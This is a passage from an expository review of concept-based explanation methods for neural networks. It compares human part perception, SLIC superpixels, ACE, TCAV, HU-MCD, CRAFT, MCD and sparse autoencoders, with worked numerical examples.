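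The short-cut rule generally did well but had clear exceptions. When asked to divide a bent arm, people cut diagonally through the elbow, from the inner bend to the outer point, although a shorter line was available. They cut a key crosswise, separating the part that enters the lock from the part the fingers hold, although lengthwise cuts would have been about as short. De Winter and Wagemans suggest that people were thinking of what the key's parts do.

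Protrusion was the strongest of the three proposed factors of salience. Its correlation with the number of people who marked a part was 0.40, while the correlation for relative size was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. People also made more cuts at sharper concavities, with a correlation of 0.29. So people tend to mark parts that protrude, and few may mark a large part that hardly does.

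Knowledge of the object also seemed to matter. Students made more cuts on outlines that were easy to recognise and agreed more often about where to put them, with 124 high-agreement parts on the easy outlines and 64 on the difficult ones. Some students separated a fish's head from its body where the outline gave almost no reason to do so. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the easy outlines also tended to have deeper concavities and parts that stuck out more. De Winter and Wagemans think the influence of knowledge was moderate, and they note that an outline lacks the colour and texture that might mark the boundary between head and body on a real fish.

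Students may have marked some parts only because the instructions required them to divide every outline, even those that looked like featureless blobs. Some students cut these blobs into halves or quarters. A map of human part boundaries made this way will therefore include some that nobody would see spontaneously.

### When people don't rely on such parts

Faces are the best-known exception, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that parts may matter less for recognising them. Tanaka and Farah (1993) found that people who had learned to recognise a set of faces identified a nose or mouth better within the whole face than on its own. The difference was much smaller for parts of houses. Psychologists call this holistic perception. The result suggests that people also remember how a face's features fit together, which no single part contains.

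Shimon Ullman and his colleagues questioned whether the useful pieces of an image have to be parts. They searched for the image fragments that were most informative about an object's category, and found that fragments of intermediate size and detail did best. Tiny fragments occur in too many other pictures, and very large ones rarely recur. A fragment chosen this way can easily include an eye and some of the nose, and so cross a part boundary defined by the minima rule.

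Philippe Schyns and his colleagues argued that people have no fixed set of visual features. People can learn a new feature when a task requires a distinction that their existing ones don't capture, so two people who have learned different categories may divide the same unfamiliar shape differently. Singh and colleagues regard such influences as no less important than the short-cut rule, but left them out of their experiments to keep them manageable. Together with the results for recognisable outlines, this means that people don't all divide an object in one way that could serve as a standard for judging a set of units. They do have strong tendencies, above all to pick out protruding pieces that end at concavities, and these are strongest for isolated objects with clear outlines. Separate tests are needed to find out whether networks share these tendencies.

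### SLIC and a hand of one colour

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, give the formula behind SLIC's clustering. For an image of N pixels and about k superpixels, the centres start S = √(N/k) pixels apart, and the algorithm moves each one slightly if it has landed on an edge. It then assigns every pixel to the centre with the smallest distance

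D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² m² ),

where d_c is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, d_s is the distance between them in the image, and m is a setting that determines how much position counts. Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment starts again. Ten rounds are usually enough. A last step attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel, so that each one is connected.

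An invented photograph, 300 pixels square, shows a hand with spread fingers against a blue wall. The hand is one uniform colour. With k = 100, the centres start 30 pixels apart and an average superpixel covers 900 pixels. The parameter m has its default value of 10, and skin and wall differ in colour by 60.

Colour matters more than position at the edge of the hand. Suppose a skin pixel is 20 pixels from a centre on the hand and only 10 pixels from a centre on the wall. Its combined distance in colour and position is (20/30) × 10, or 6.7, from the hand centre and √(60² + 3.3²), or about 60.1, from the wall centre. The pixel therefore joins the superpixel on the hand, and the boundary follows the hand's outline.

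The hand has no colour differences within it, so once a centre's pixels are all skin, d_c is zero for every other skin pixel and the formula reduces to D = m × d_s/S. Each pixel then goes to the nearest centre, and the boundary between two superpixels runs midway between their centres. A finger 30 pixels wide and 110 long will end up in three or four pieces, one of which may well include some of the palm.

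The minima rule divides this hand quite differently, by marking the clefts between the fingers. The middle finger has a cleft on each side, and the short-cut rule joins the two with a line across the base of the finger. The little finger has a cleft only on its inner side, so the cut runs from there to a nearby point on the outer edge. Cuts like these separate the five digits from the palm.

| Place in the picture | Minima and short-cut rules | SLIC |
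|---|---|---|
| Edge between hand and wall | Taken as given | Boundary, because the colours differ |
| Base of the middle finger | Boundary, from cleft to cleft | Boundary only if two centres happen to lie equally far from it |
| Straight stretch along a finger | No boundary | Probably one or more boundaries |
| Wide band of red paint across the palm | No boundary | Boundaries along the edges of the paint |

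A different setting would not make the superpixels match the fingers. With k = 10, the starting centres are about 95 pixels apart and the superpixels are much larger, but the boundaries inside the hand still depend only on distance to the centres. The clefts can affect these boundaries indirectly, by limiting which pixels are assigned to a centre and therefore where it moves. If the hand were 15 pixels further to the right, the boundaries could fall in different places on it because the starting grid would be aligned differently, but the clefts would stay in the same places on the hand.

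The example is deliberately difficult for SLIC. A real hand has shadows and creases, and Hoffman and Richards mention evidence that certain changes in shading often lie at or near the places where a surface bends most sharply. Superpixels may therefore follow some part boundaries because a colour edge runs along them. The minima rule also needs an outline and doesn't explain how to find one in a photograph, whereas SLIC starts from the pixels. Still, the example shows that superpixels have no built-in preference for parts. They are more likely to cut a large, plain part into fragments than to isolate it, and in an image with strongly coloured patterns they may follow the patterns instead.

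### Where human judgement comes in

Researchers choose superpixel algorithms and settings partly by how well the results match regions drawn by people, although SLIC's formula uses no human input. Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with other algorithms on 300 photographs from a Berkeley collection. About ten people had drawn region boundaries for each photograph. *Boundary recall* is the share of hand-drawn edges that have a superpixel boundary within two pixels. With about 500 superpixels per image, SLIC reached 0.82, and the best of the other methods reached 0.84. *Under-segmentation error* measures how far superpixels spill over the edges of hand-drawn regions. SLIC had the lowest error, 0.19, which means that the superpixels needed to cover all of the hand-drawn regions added up to 19 per cent more area than the image, not counting very small overlaps.

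Both measures favour superpixels whose boundaries follow the lines people drew, and neither penalises extra lines. If every pixel were its own superpixel, boundary recall would be a perfect 1 and the error would be 0, although nobody would call a pixel a part. A good score means that superpixels can be combined into the human regions, but not that any single superpixel matches a region. And if nobody drew a line across the base of a finger, the scores don't depend on whether a superpixel boundary falls there. Testing against human drawings therefore only weakly favours superpixels that match human parts.

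The choice of resolution can have more influence. Depending on k, superpixels in the same photograph of a van might cover a bolt, a wheel or most of a side panel. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one that produces recognisable pieces has brought a human idea of a part into the analysis, even though the algorithm itself uses no such idea. The minima rule also requires this choice, because it gives different parts at different scales. People can bring in their idea of a part more directly by drawing the regions themselves, as LIMEcraft allows.

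Learned segmentation models draw boundaries that reflect human judgement. Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, is the best-known example. People first outlined objects and their parts with help from early versions of the model. The model learned from these masks (a mask is the set of pixels in one region) and then automatically generated most of the more than one billion masks in its final training set. When a user clicks on a point, the model can return several nested masks, such as those for a whole person, their jacket and its pocket.

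If the people who made the early masks tended to outline fingers separately, such a model can learn to separate a finger from the palm even where no colour edge runs between them, without anyone programming the minima rule into it. Concept discovery methods that use its masks as units would then start with something close to human parts, which SLIC would produce only by chance.

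## The case for explaining in human-like parts

The argument for human-like parts is that a list of patterns is of little use to a reader who can't recognise them, however accurately it describes the network. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues argue that importance scores for single pixels describe a prediction at the wrong level, because people think by grouping similar examples. Experts also often want to ask about their own concepts. Meteorologists, for example, talk about the eye of a storm, and researchers have shown that "eye" matters to a network that recognises Category 4 cyclones.

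Ghorbani and colleagues turned this view into three requirements:

- *Meaningfulness*: each example of a concept means something on its own, and different people understand it in similar ways.
- *Coherency*: the examples look alike, and they differ from examples of other concepts.
- *Importance*: the network needs the concept to predict the category correctly.

Importance depends on the network's predictions, while meaningfulness and coherency depend on how people judge the examples. Requiring an example to be meaningful "on its own" is demanding. The distance between a van's wheels means something in a picture of a van, but it can't be cut out and shown separately. A wheel, a face or a patch of fur easily meets the requirement.

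### How ACE finds concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each of 100 categories, they took 50 photographs and used SLIC to cut every photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. They hoped the three sizes would capture objects, parts and textures. This gives 145 superpixels per photograph, or about 7,250 per category.

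ACE enlarges each superpixel for the network without preserving its proportions and fills the area around it with grey. It then records the activations at a late layer. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing textures and later ones are better for comparing objects.

A clustering algorithm sorts the pieces into 25 groups by their activations. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each group and discards the rest, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces survive. It then drops whole groups that are too rare. A group stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

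- Its pieces come from more than half of the photographs.
- Its pieces come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and it has more than 50 members.
- It has more than 100 members.

(These sizes must refer to the groups before trimming, since trimming leaves only 40.)

Ghorbani and colleagues say that a person could pick out the meaningful segments and sort them into concepts, but using algorithms takes less human labor.

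### How TCAV scores a concept

ACE's last step uses an older method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Originally, a user chose a concept such as "striped" and collected pictures that showed it, along with random pictures. Thirty pictures were enough in some experiments. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped pictures.

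For a picture with activation a, the sensitivity of a category's score to the concept is

S = ∇h(a) · v,

where h(a) is the score that the remaining layers compute from a. If the gradient ∇h(a) is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the category's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 45 of 50 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9, whether the effect is strong or barely there.

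Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV doesn't require a concept to be a part, so explanations can use human concepts without using human-like parts. Its examples are whole pictures, and Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures and gender as well as objects. In one check, they built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes.

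TCAV needs somebody to think of the concept first. ACE removed this requirement by supplying examples automatically, but its examples are all pieces of photographs, so it can't test concepts that don't fit into a piece.

### What people made of ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 30 people. In the first task, each person saw six images and had to find the one that didn't belong. People were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with concepts that other people had labelled. The difference means little this close to 100, but ACE's groups clearly look coherent.

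In the second task, people compared four segments from one concept with four random segments from the same category, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6 per cent of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They seem to have recognised the same thing but disagreed about how much of it the concept included.

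The researchers tested the concepts' importance by adding and removing them in 1,000 new photographs. With only the five highest-scoring concepts present, the network reached about 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had got right.

This is good evidence that the regions matter, but tests that only remove and restore pieces provide little evidence about whether their arrangement matters. Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered pieces at random over blank pictures, which tests arrangement better. The human tests are limited too, because people judged the groups that ACE had kept, so their answers can't show what it had discarded.

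### Where other concepts drop out

ACE can lose a concept that isn't a part at nearly every step. The examples in this table are invented.

| Step | A concept that could be lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into superpixels | The logo is above the wheels | Few pieces, if any, contain both |
| Enlarging each piece | One wheel is bigger than the other | Every piece ends up about the same size |
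| Filling the surroundings with grey | A disc is a hubcap because it is on a car | The car is gone |
| Clustering | The whole picture has a yellow tint | Yellow sky and yellow road go into different groups |
| Keeping the 40 closest pieces | Something is damaged | Damaged objects may look very different from each other |
| Dropping rare groups | A watermark appears in 10 of the 50 photographs | The group needs more than 100 members to stay |
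| Scoring with TCAV | A logo counts for the category only when no badge is present | Its effect is positive in some pictures and negative in others |

Some of these losses are deliberate. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as large as the other. This grouping helps show whether the network uses windows, but it removes the evidence needed to tell whether the network uses relative size.

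"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" states that ACE covers only "groups of pixels". It also suggests that the few incoherent groups ACE returned may come from errors, or may contain things that are similar to the network but not to people. A group of the latter kind is a defect if the aim is a readable explanation, but it could be the most informative result if the aim is to find out what the network represents.

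### Contiguous parts and completeness

ACE doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour its concepts account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They replace the activations at one layer with a table of how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input. A small extra network turns the table back into activations, and the original network completes the calculation. The *completeness score* is

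(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With 50 categories, chance accuracy is 2 per cent. If the original network is right 90 per cent of the time and the concepts alone give 75 per cent, completeness is (75 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 73/88, or 0.83.

The method looks for concepts that make this score high, with a bonus for concepts that closely match their nearest examples and differ from each other. It also has a *contiguity constraint*, which requires each concept to correspond to a connected part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a run of words. In the 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues justify the constraint by saying that contiguous parts are easier for people to interpret, which doesn't imply that the network's own concepts are contiguous.

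A test on film reviews used ten consecutive words as the unit. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network with 90 per cent accuracy. Adding five passages from the most negative concept to the end of each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the concept affected the network's output.

Even a completeness of 0.97 can't rule out concepts that cross the ten-word boundaries. The table records where each concept occurs as well as how strongly. If the listed concepts are "logo" and "wheels", the rest of the network can still use the table to detect that the logo is above the wheels. The list would then be nearly complete by this measure even though it omits the arrangement.

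A low score is more informative. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of features are present. Leaving just one feature off the list makes the answer unpredictable, so completeness falls from 1 to 0.

They also compared methods on artificial images, each containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which five determined the labels. People looked at the examples each method returned and named the shape those examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method. With ACE, they identified an average of 2.75 when it used superpixels and 3.0 when it used patches. Here the way of searching for concepts made much more difference than the choice between superpixels and patches. But every correct answer was a single connected shape, which suits a method that looks for contiguous concepts.

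### Segments from a learned model

Ghorbani and colleagues knew that many superpixels would be meaningless or mix several objects. They used SLIC because it was fast and let them choose the resolution. Segment Anything produced much better outlines, and Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) used it in *Explain Any Concept* (EAC) to explain one prediction at a time.

EAC computes a Shapley value for each mask. Running a large network on thousands of masked pictures is slow, so EAC trains a small substitute that reuses the network's final layer and only has to imitate the network on the picture being explained. EAC then shows the user only the parts of the picture covered by the most important masks. Sun and colleagues report that EAC did better than pixel and superpixel methods when they added or removed regions in order of importance, and that people found its explanations easier to interpret.

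Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a highly faithful explanation may be too obscure to understand, and that large superpixels are easier to read but less accurate than small ones.

EAC gets better outlines but depends on the segmentation model. *ShapBPT* (2026), which presents a competing method that keeps splitting regions, points out that EAC computes its scores once, on the initial masks. If those masks miss an important region, EAC can't recover it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) reports a warning that EAC could explain predictions about medical images with irrelevant concepts such as cats or trains.

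Later segmentation models are tied even more closely to human categories. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that finds every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its training data covers four million concept labels. If an explanation method used such a model to divide images into units, those units would depend on language as well as visible outlines.

### HU-MCD

Each EAC concept is a region of a single picture rather than a pattern that recurs across many. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) returns to recurring patterns. Its method, HU-MCD, keeps the multi-directional concepts of the earlier MCD but takes its units from Segment Anything instead of a grid.

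The HU-MCD experiments used ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet categories, with 400 photographs for each. Segment Anything divides each photograph as finely as it can, and HU-MCD keeps the segments that cover at least 1 per cent of the photograph. For each category, it sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, which ranged from 11 for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". Clusters with 50 segments or fewer don't count as concepts.

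For each cluster, HU-MCD finds the main directions in which its activations vary. Together these directions form the concept's subspace. An activation φ in the last hidden layer then splits into one piece per concept and a remainder:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ + φ_rest.

The network computes a category's score by multiplying φ by a list of weights w and adding the results, so w · φ₁ is the first concept's contribution. In an invented example, a score of 10 for "police van" consists of 4 from the logo, 3 from the wheels, 1 from the road and 2 from the remainder. The contributions add up to the score exactly, but only in a layer followed by purely linear steps.

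HU-MCD calculates completeness from the network's weights, so its values aren't comparable with the 0.97 for film reviews. Across the ten categories, completeness ranged from 0.65 for "airliner" to 0.79 for "police van", with an average of 0.70. By this measure, the discovered concepts leave roughly 30 per cent of what determines a category's score unexplained. The unexplained share could be noise, rare parts or relations between parts, and completeness doesn't distinguish between them.

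The researchers also removed and restored concepts in 500 new photographs, in order of contribution. When they removed concepts, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's ranking than with ACE's or MCD's. When they restored concepts to an empty picture, HU-MCD performed as well as MCD or better, and ACE performed close to random. They published these results as curves without a summary number. They used only concepts that appeared in at least 75 per cent of the pictures, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

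In the user study, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same category, and had to match the region to its concept. They could choose up to three concepts or none. Each person did this five times for each method, giving 205 answers per method. People also marked the concepts they recognised and described them in one or two words.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
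|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts people recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts people recognised and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's lead is large and statistically significant. ACE's results are far below its 99 per cent in the earlier study, probably because this task was harder. People had to tell apart five concepts from the same category, whereas finding an odd image requires only that the others look alike.

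Grobrügge and colleagues credit Segment Anything for the improvement, because it was trained on outlines that people had drawn or checked. This is plausible, but HU-MCD also differs from ACE in how it feeds segments to the network and how it clusters them. The user study didn't test these changes separately. The researchers excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20 per cent of the regions correctly, which may have raised all the scores. Participants still failed to recognise about a third of HU-MCD's concepts.

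HU-MCD can also find concepts outside the named object. For "tailed frog", one of its concepts was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. This is a practical strength of the approach, because anyone can immediately see that hands are irrelevant to what a frog is, and a user could then check whether the classifier relies on them.

### Are isolated segments a fair test?

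The activations may reflect ACE's grey filler instead of the piece. Jain and colleagues found the same problem with blacked-out squares in ResNet-50, the network that HU-MCD explains.

HU-MCD avoids filler by leaving the segment at its original size and position and sending a mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer, the mask removes values that depend only on hidden pixels. An earlier version padded the edge of the segment with the average colour of neighbouring pixels, but Segment Anything's outlines are so tight that this could turn a tyre into a uniform blob. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first layer. That layer's detectors cover 7 by 7 pixels, so they can take in a band about three pixels wide around the segment, which is enough to preserve its shape.

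A large mask can also reveal the outline of an object it leaves out. For example, a mask of the sky around an aeroplane has an aeroplane-shaped hole, which the network might recognise. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the picture, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly at the edges to hide the outline.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared this procedure with grey filler, with segments either kept at their original size or enlarged. Their masking gave better results when they removed and restored concepts, while the two filler versions performed about equally. So the way a segment enters the network affects the quality of the explanation, and HU-MCD's masking is a good way to address the complaint about artificial backgrounds.

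HU-MCD's masking doesn't restore the context, so the method would still miss a hubcap that the network recognises only by the car around it. HU-MCD also processes the logo and the wheels separately, so their arrangement can't form a cluster however well the masking works.

### When the background gets into a concept

Leaving out the context also has an advantage, because a concept vector can encode the background without anyone noticing. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They trained linear classifiers to find concepts such as "cat" or "train" in the activations of seven networks, using whole photographs with the objects outlined. Then they pasted the objects onto new backgrounds and measured how well the predicted region overlapped with the object's true region.

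The background often changed the overlap. Compared with the average over all backgrounds, the overlap for "train" was 32.5 per cent lower in engine rooms and 14.8 per cent higher in fields. For "cat" it was 8.4 per cent higher indoors, and for "potted plant" 16.5 per cent lower in gardens. Schwalbe and colleagues are especially concerned about animals on roads, because a car's vision system has to detect them, but their figures for this case are modest. With one of their two methods, the overlap for "red fox" was only 0.9 per cent lower on roads, compared with 9.7 per cent lower for "street sign".

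Some of these effects have ordinary visual causes. For example, a potted plant is hard to separate from other plants, and engine rooms were difficult for most concepts. Other effects suggest that the classifier used the setting as evidence for the object. If so, the label "cat" would be easy to understand but partly wrong, because the vector would represent something closer to "cat indoors".

Training the concept classifiers on objects with random backgrounds made them work better on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. If this training removes the background bias, the bias probably came from the example pictures, but if it remains, the network itself may combine the object with its setting.

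Isolating segments prevents most of the first kind of bias, since hardly any background reaches the network. But it also hides the second kind, because a network that represents foxes and fields together would appear to have a simple concept of a fox.

One way to avoid this mismatch is to build the classifier from segments. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses Segment Anything to cut out regions, scores each one separately for every category, and combines the scores with learned weights. The explanation comes from the same scores as the prediction, so people see the same segments that the classifier uses. This works only for classifiers designed that way, so it can't explain a network already trained on whole pictures.

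## The case for using the model's own patches and tokens

A more basic objection to segments is that they come from outside the network, however good their outlines are. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* objects that ACE's superpixels don't depend on the model, so a segment may not correspond to anything that the model treats as one thing. Segment Anything also draws its outlines without using the network under study. The alternative is to run the whole picture or text through the network, read the activation at every position where the network computes one, and use an algorithm to look for concepts among these activations. Researchers still choose the layer and the number of concepts, but they don't decide beforehand that a concept should look like a part.

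MCD also leaves out any mathematical term that favors readable concepts, because such a term could make a network look more interpretable than it is. The drawback is that non-experts may find the results confusing at first, since networks probably don't rely entirely on human-like features.

### CRAFT: crops instead of segments

CRAFT, the method that linked the astronaut photograph to "dirt" and "ski pants", goes part of the way. It gives up segments but still shows the network one piece at a time:

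1. Collect the pictures that the network assigned to a category, including those it got wrong.
2. Take random rectangular crops and enlarge each one to the size of a full picture.
3. Run each crop through the network up to a late layer and average the activations over all positions. Each crop becomes one row of the table A.
4. Factorise A into a table U of concept amounts and a table V of concept vectors.

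Fel and colleagues consider crops a safer input than regions surrounded by grey, because developers commonly train current networks on crops. But crop boundaries are random and don't tend to follow an object's parts, so one crop can contain a logo, a wheel and the gap between them.

The fourth step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² over matrices U and V with no negative entries. Suppose a crop's activation is (4, 2, 6) and two concept vectors are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Twice the first plus twice the second gives exactly (4, 2, 6), so the crop's coefficient for each concept is 2. Because no entries are negative, concepts can't cancel each other, which tends to give vectors with many zeros.

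Late layers often merge several concepts of one category, because by the end the network only has to separate the categories. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues showed 73 people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept.

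CRAFT scores concepts by multiplying their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and sending the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. Because each index includes joint effects, the indices add up to more than 1 when concepts interact. For example, if a model's output were the product of the amounts of "logo" and "wheels", each concept would have an index of 4/7, and the two would add up to 8/7. If the output were the sum of the amounts, the indices would add up to 1.

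Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people. Participants studied pictures with a model's answers and explanations of those answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heat maps | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
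| Leaves that non-experts find hard to classify | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

None of the methods helped on the fox task. On the other two tasks, people learned more from concepts built on random crops than from those built on superpixels, so a unit doesn't have to follow the outline of a part to be useful to people. But the two methods also differ in how they group and score concepts, and the test didn't include segments from a learned model.

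### MCD: concepts with many directions

CRAFT would still miss a hubcap that the network recognises only by the car around it. MCD avoids this by running the whole picture through the network. Its unit is the activation φ at a single position in the last hidden layer.

MCD groups activations that lie in the same *subspace*, the set of all mixtures of a few directions. Distance is a poor guide to which activations belong together, because the point (1, 1) is much closer to (2, 0) than to (10, 10), although (10, 10) is the same pattern at ten times the strength. MCD's clustering algorithm therefore tries to rebuild each activation from as few of the others as possible, and groups activations that help to rebuild one another. It then finds the main directions within each group, which define the concept.

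MCD measures completeness by splitting w, the network's list of weights for a category, into a part that the concepts' directions can reproduce and a remainder, w⊥, at right angles to all of them:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

If |w|² is 100 and |w⊥|² is 30, then η is 0.70. On a ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per category to reach an η of 0.5, while a method that allowed only one direction per concept needed 146.7. This comparison overstates MCD's advantage, because its concepts averaged 44.2 directions each, or roughly 210 in total per category. A concept with 44 directions can contain several patterns that a user might want to tell apart.

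For "police van", MCD reached 0.5 with five concepts, which looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. Most are parts or markings of a van, although nothing in the method favours parts. But the HU-MCD user study showed that such concepts can be hard to recognise.

The design of these networks supports reading single positions. They average the last layer's activations over the whole picture before multiplying by w, so a category's score is the average of w · φ over all positions, plus a constant. No step after that layer compares one position with another. If the score depends on the logo being above the wheels, that arrangement must already affect the last layer's activation at one or more positions. A search of these activations could in principle find the arrangement, though its effect at each position may be small.

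A standard vision transformer computes its answer from an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch, so neither this argument nor MCD's completeness score applies to its patches. Both apply to Swin, a vision transformer that averages its patches at the end.

### Sparse autoencoders on single tokens

Language models handle far more topics than a classifier does for one category, so they need a much larger dictionary. Their individual neurons don't work well as its entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by spreading each pattern over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several patterns.

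A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns as directions. Its decoder rebuilds an activation x from m features,

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a fixed offset. The encoder computes these amounts:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

Training adjusts the directions dᵢ and eᵢ and the offsets b and cᵢ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all activations:

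|x − x̂|² + λ [ f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x) ].

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity. The setting λ is the *sparsity budget*, and the higher it is, the fewer features are active at once. Some later versions set the budget directly by keeping only the K most active features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

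If the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the penalty lowers the best amount for a feature from c, the size of its pattern in the activation, to c − λ/2, or to zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a pattern of size 3 is reduced to 2.5, and any pattern smaller than 0.5 is reduced to zero. A tint that adds only 0.2 to each patch's activation would therefore be reduced to zero in every patch, however many it covers.

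The loss doesn't measure whether the network uses a pattern or whether a person would recognise it. It also treats every position separately, so a relation between two tokens can become a feature only if the network already represents it at one of them.

### How much context one activation contains

The best argument for analyzing single positions is that self-attention brings in information from elsewhere in the input, so networks do represent concepts there that span several patches or tokens. Recent experiments give some idea of how much of this information a position holds and how a dictionary represents it.

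Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without category labels. Other researchers have built a large concept dictionary for DINOv2. Kumar and Jain resized 900 photographs to 32 by 32 patches and cut out crops of 20 by 20 patches along the patch boundaries. A patch in the crop has exactly the same pixels as in the full picture, but its surroundings and its position in the grid change. They measured 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the patch's activation in the full picture and its activation in the crop.

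Activations changed considerably, even in background far from any object, where the average change in the sixth layer of one model was 0.228, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 in untrained networks. Part of this change comes from the new grid position. To isolate the effect of objects, Kumar and Jain divided the change in background patches 4 to 16 pixels from an object by the change in background patches at least 64 pixels away. They did this for a small and a larger model, each with and without *register tokens*, which are extra input positions that don't correspond to any place in the image.

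| Change near objects ÷ change far from them | Small | Small, with registers | Larger | Larger, with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest ratio | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| Last of 12 layers | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Layer 5, at the same image position | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.20 |

The strong effect of nearby objects in the top row may be due at least partly to position, because objects in these photographs tend to be near the centre, where activations may change more for other reasons. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same position in the image, the effect vanished in the models without registers and shrank to between 8 and 20 per cent in the others. Some of the remaining effect may come from patches that include a few pixels of the object. The evidence for an effect of context in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for a specific effect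 of nearby objects. Most of the contrast has gone by the last layer, so a dictionary trained there might miss information about nearby objects that was available in earlier layers.

An activation that changes with its surroundings won't necessarily yield features that describe them. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, examined the features themselves. They used a small transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each token is a coded event, such as a laboratory result or a drug. At every layer, they trained an SAE with 3,072 features, of which 16 could be active at once. These are the results for outpatients:

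| | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features active on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Many features at the input detect a single token, but by layer 6 features are much broader. In a model of intensive-care records, one feature responded to a high level of troponin (a sign of heart damage), a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three kinds of sedating drug that doctors often combine for patients on ventilators.

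Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the second feature as a treatment pattern, but it could also be a simple category, "sedating drug", that activates on any one of the three. Counting token types can't distinguish a feature for a combination of events from one for a class of interchangeable events, and only the combination crosses unit boundaries. Individual features were also unstable. Only 21 per cent reappeared when the researchers retrained from different random starting points.

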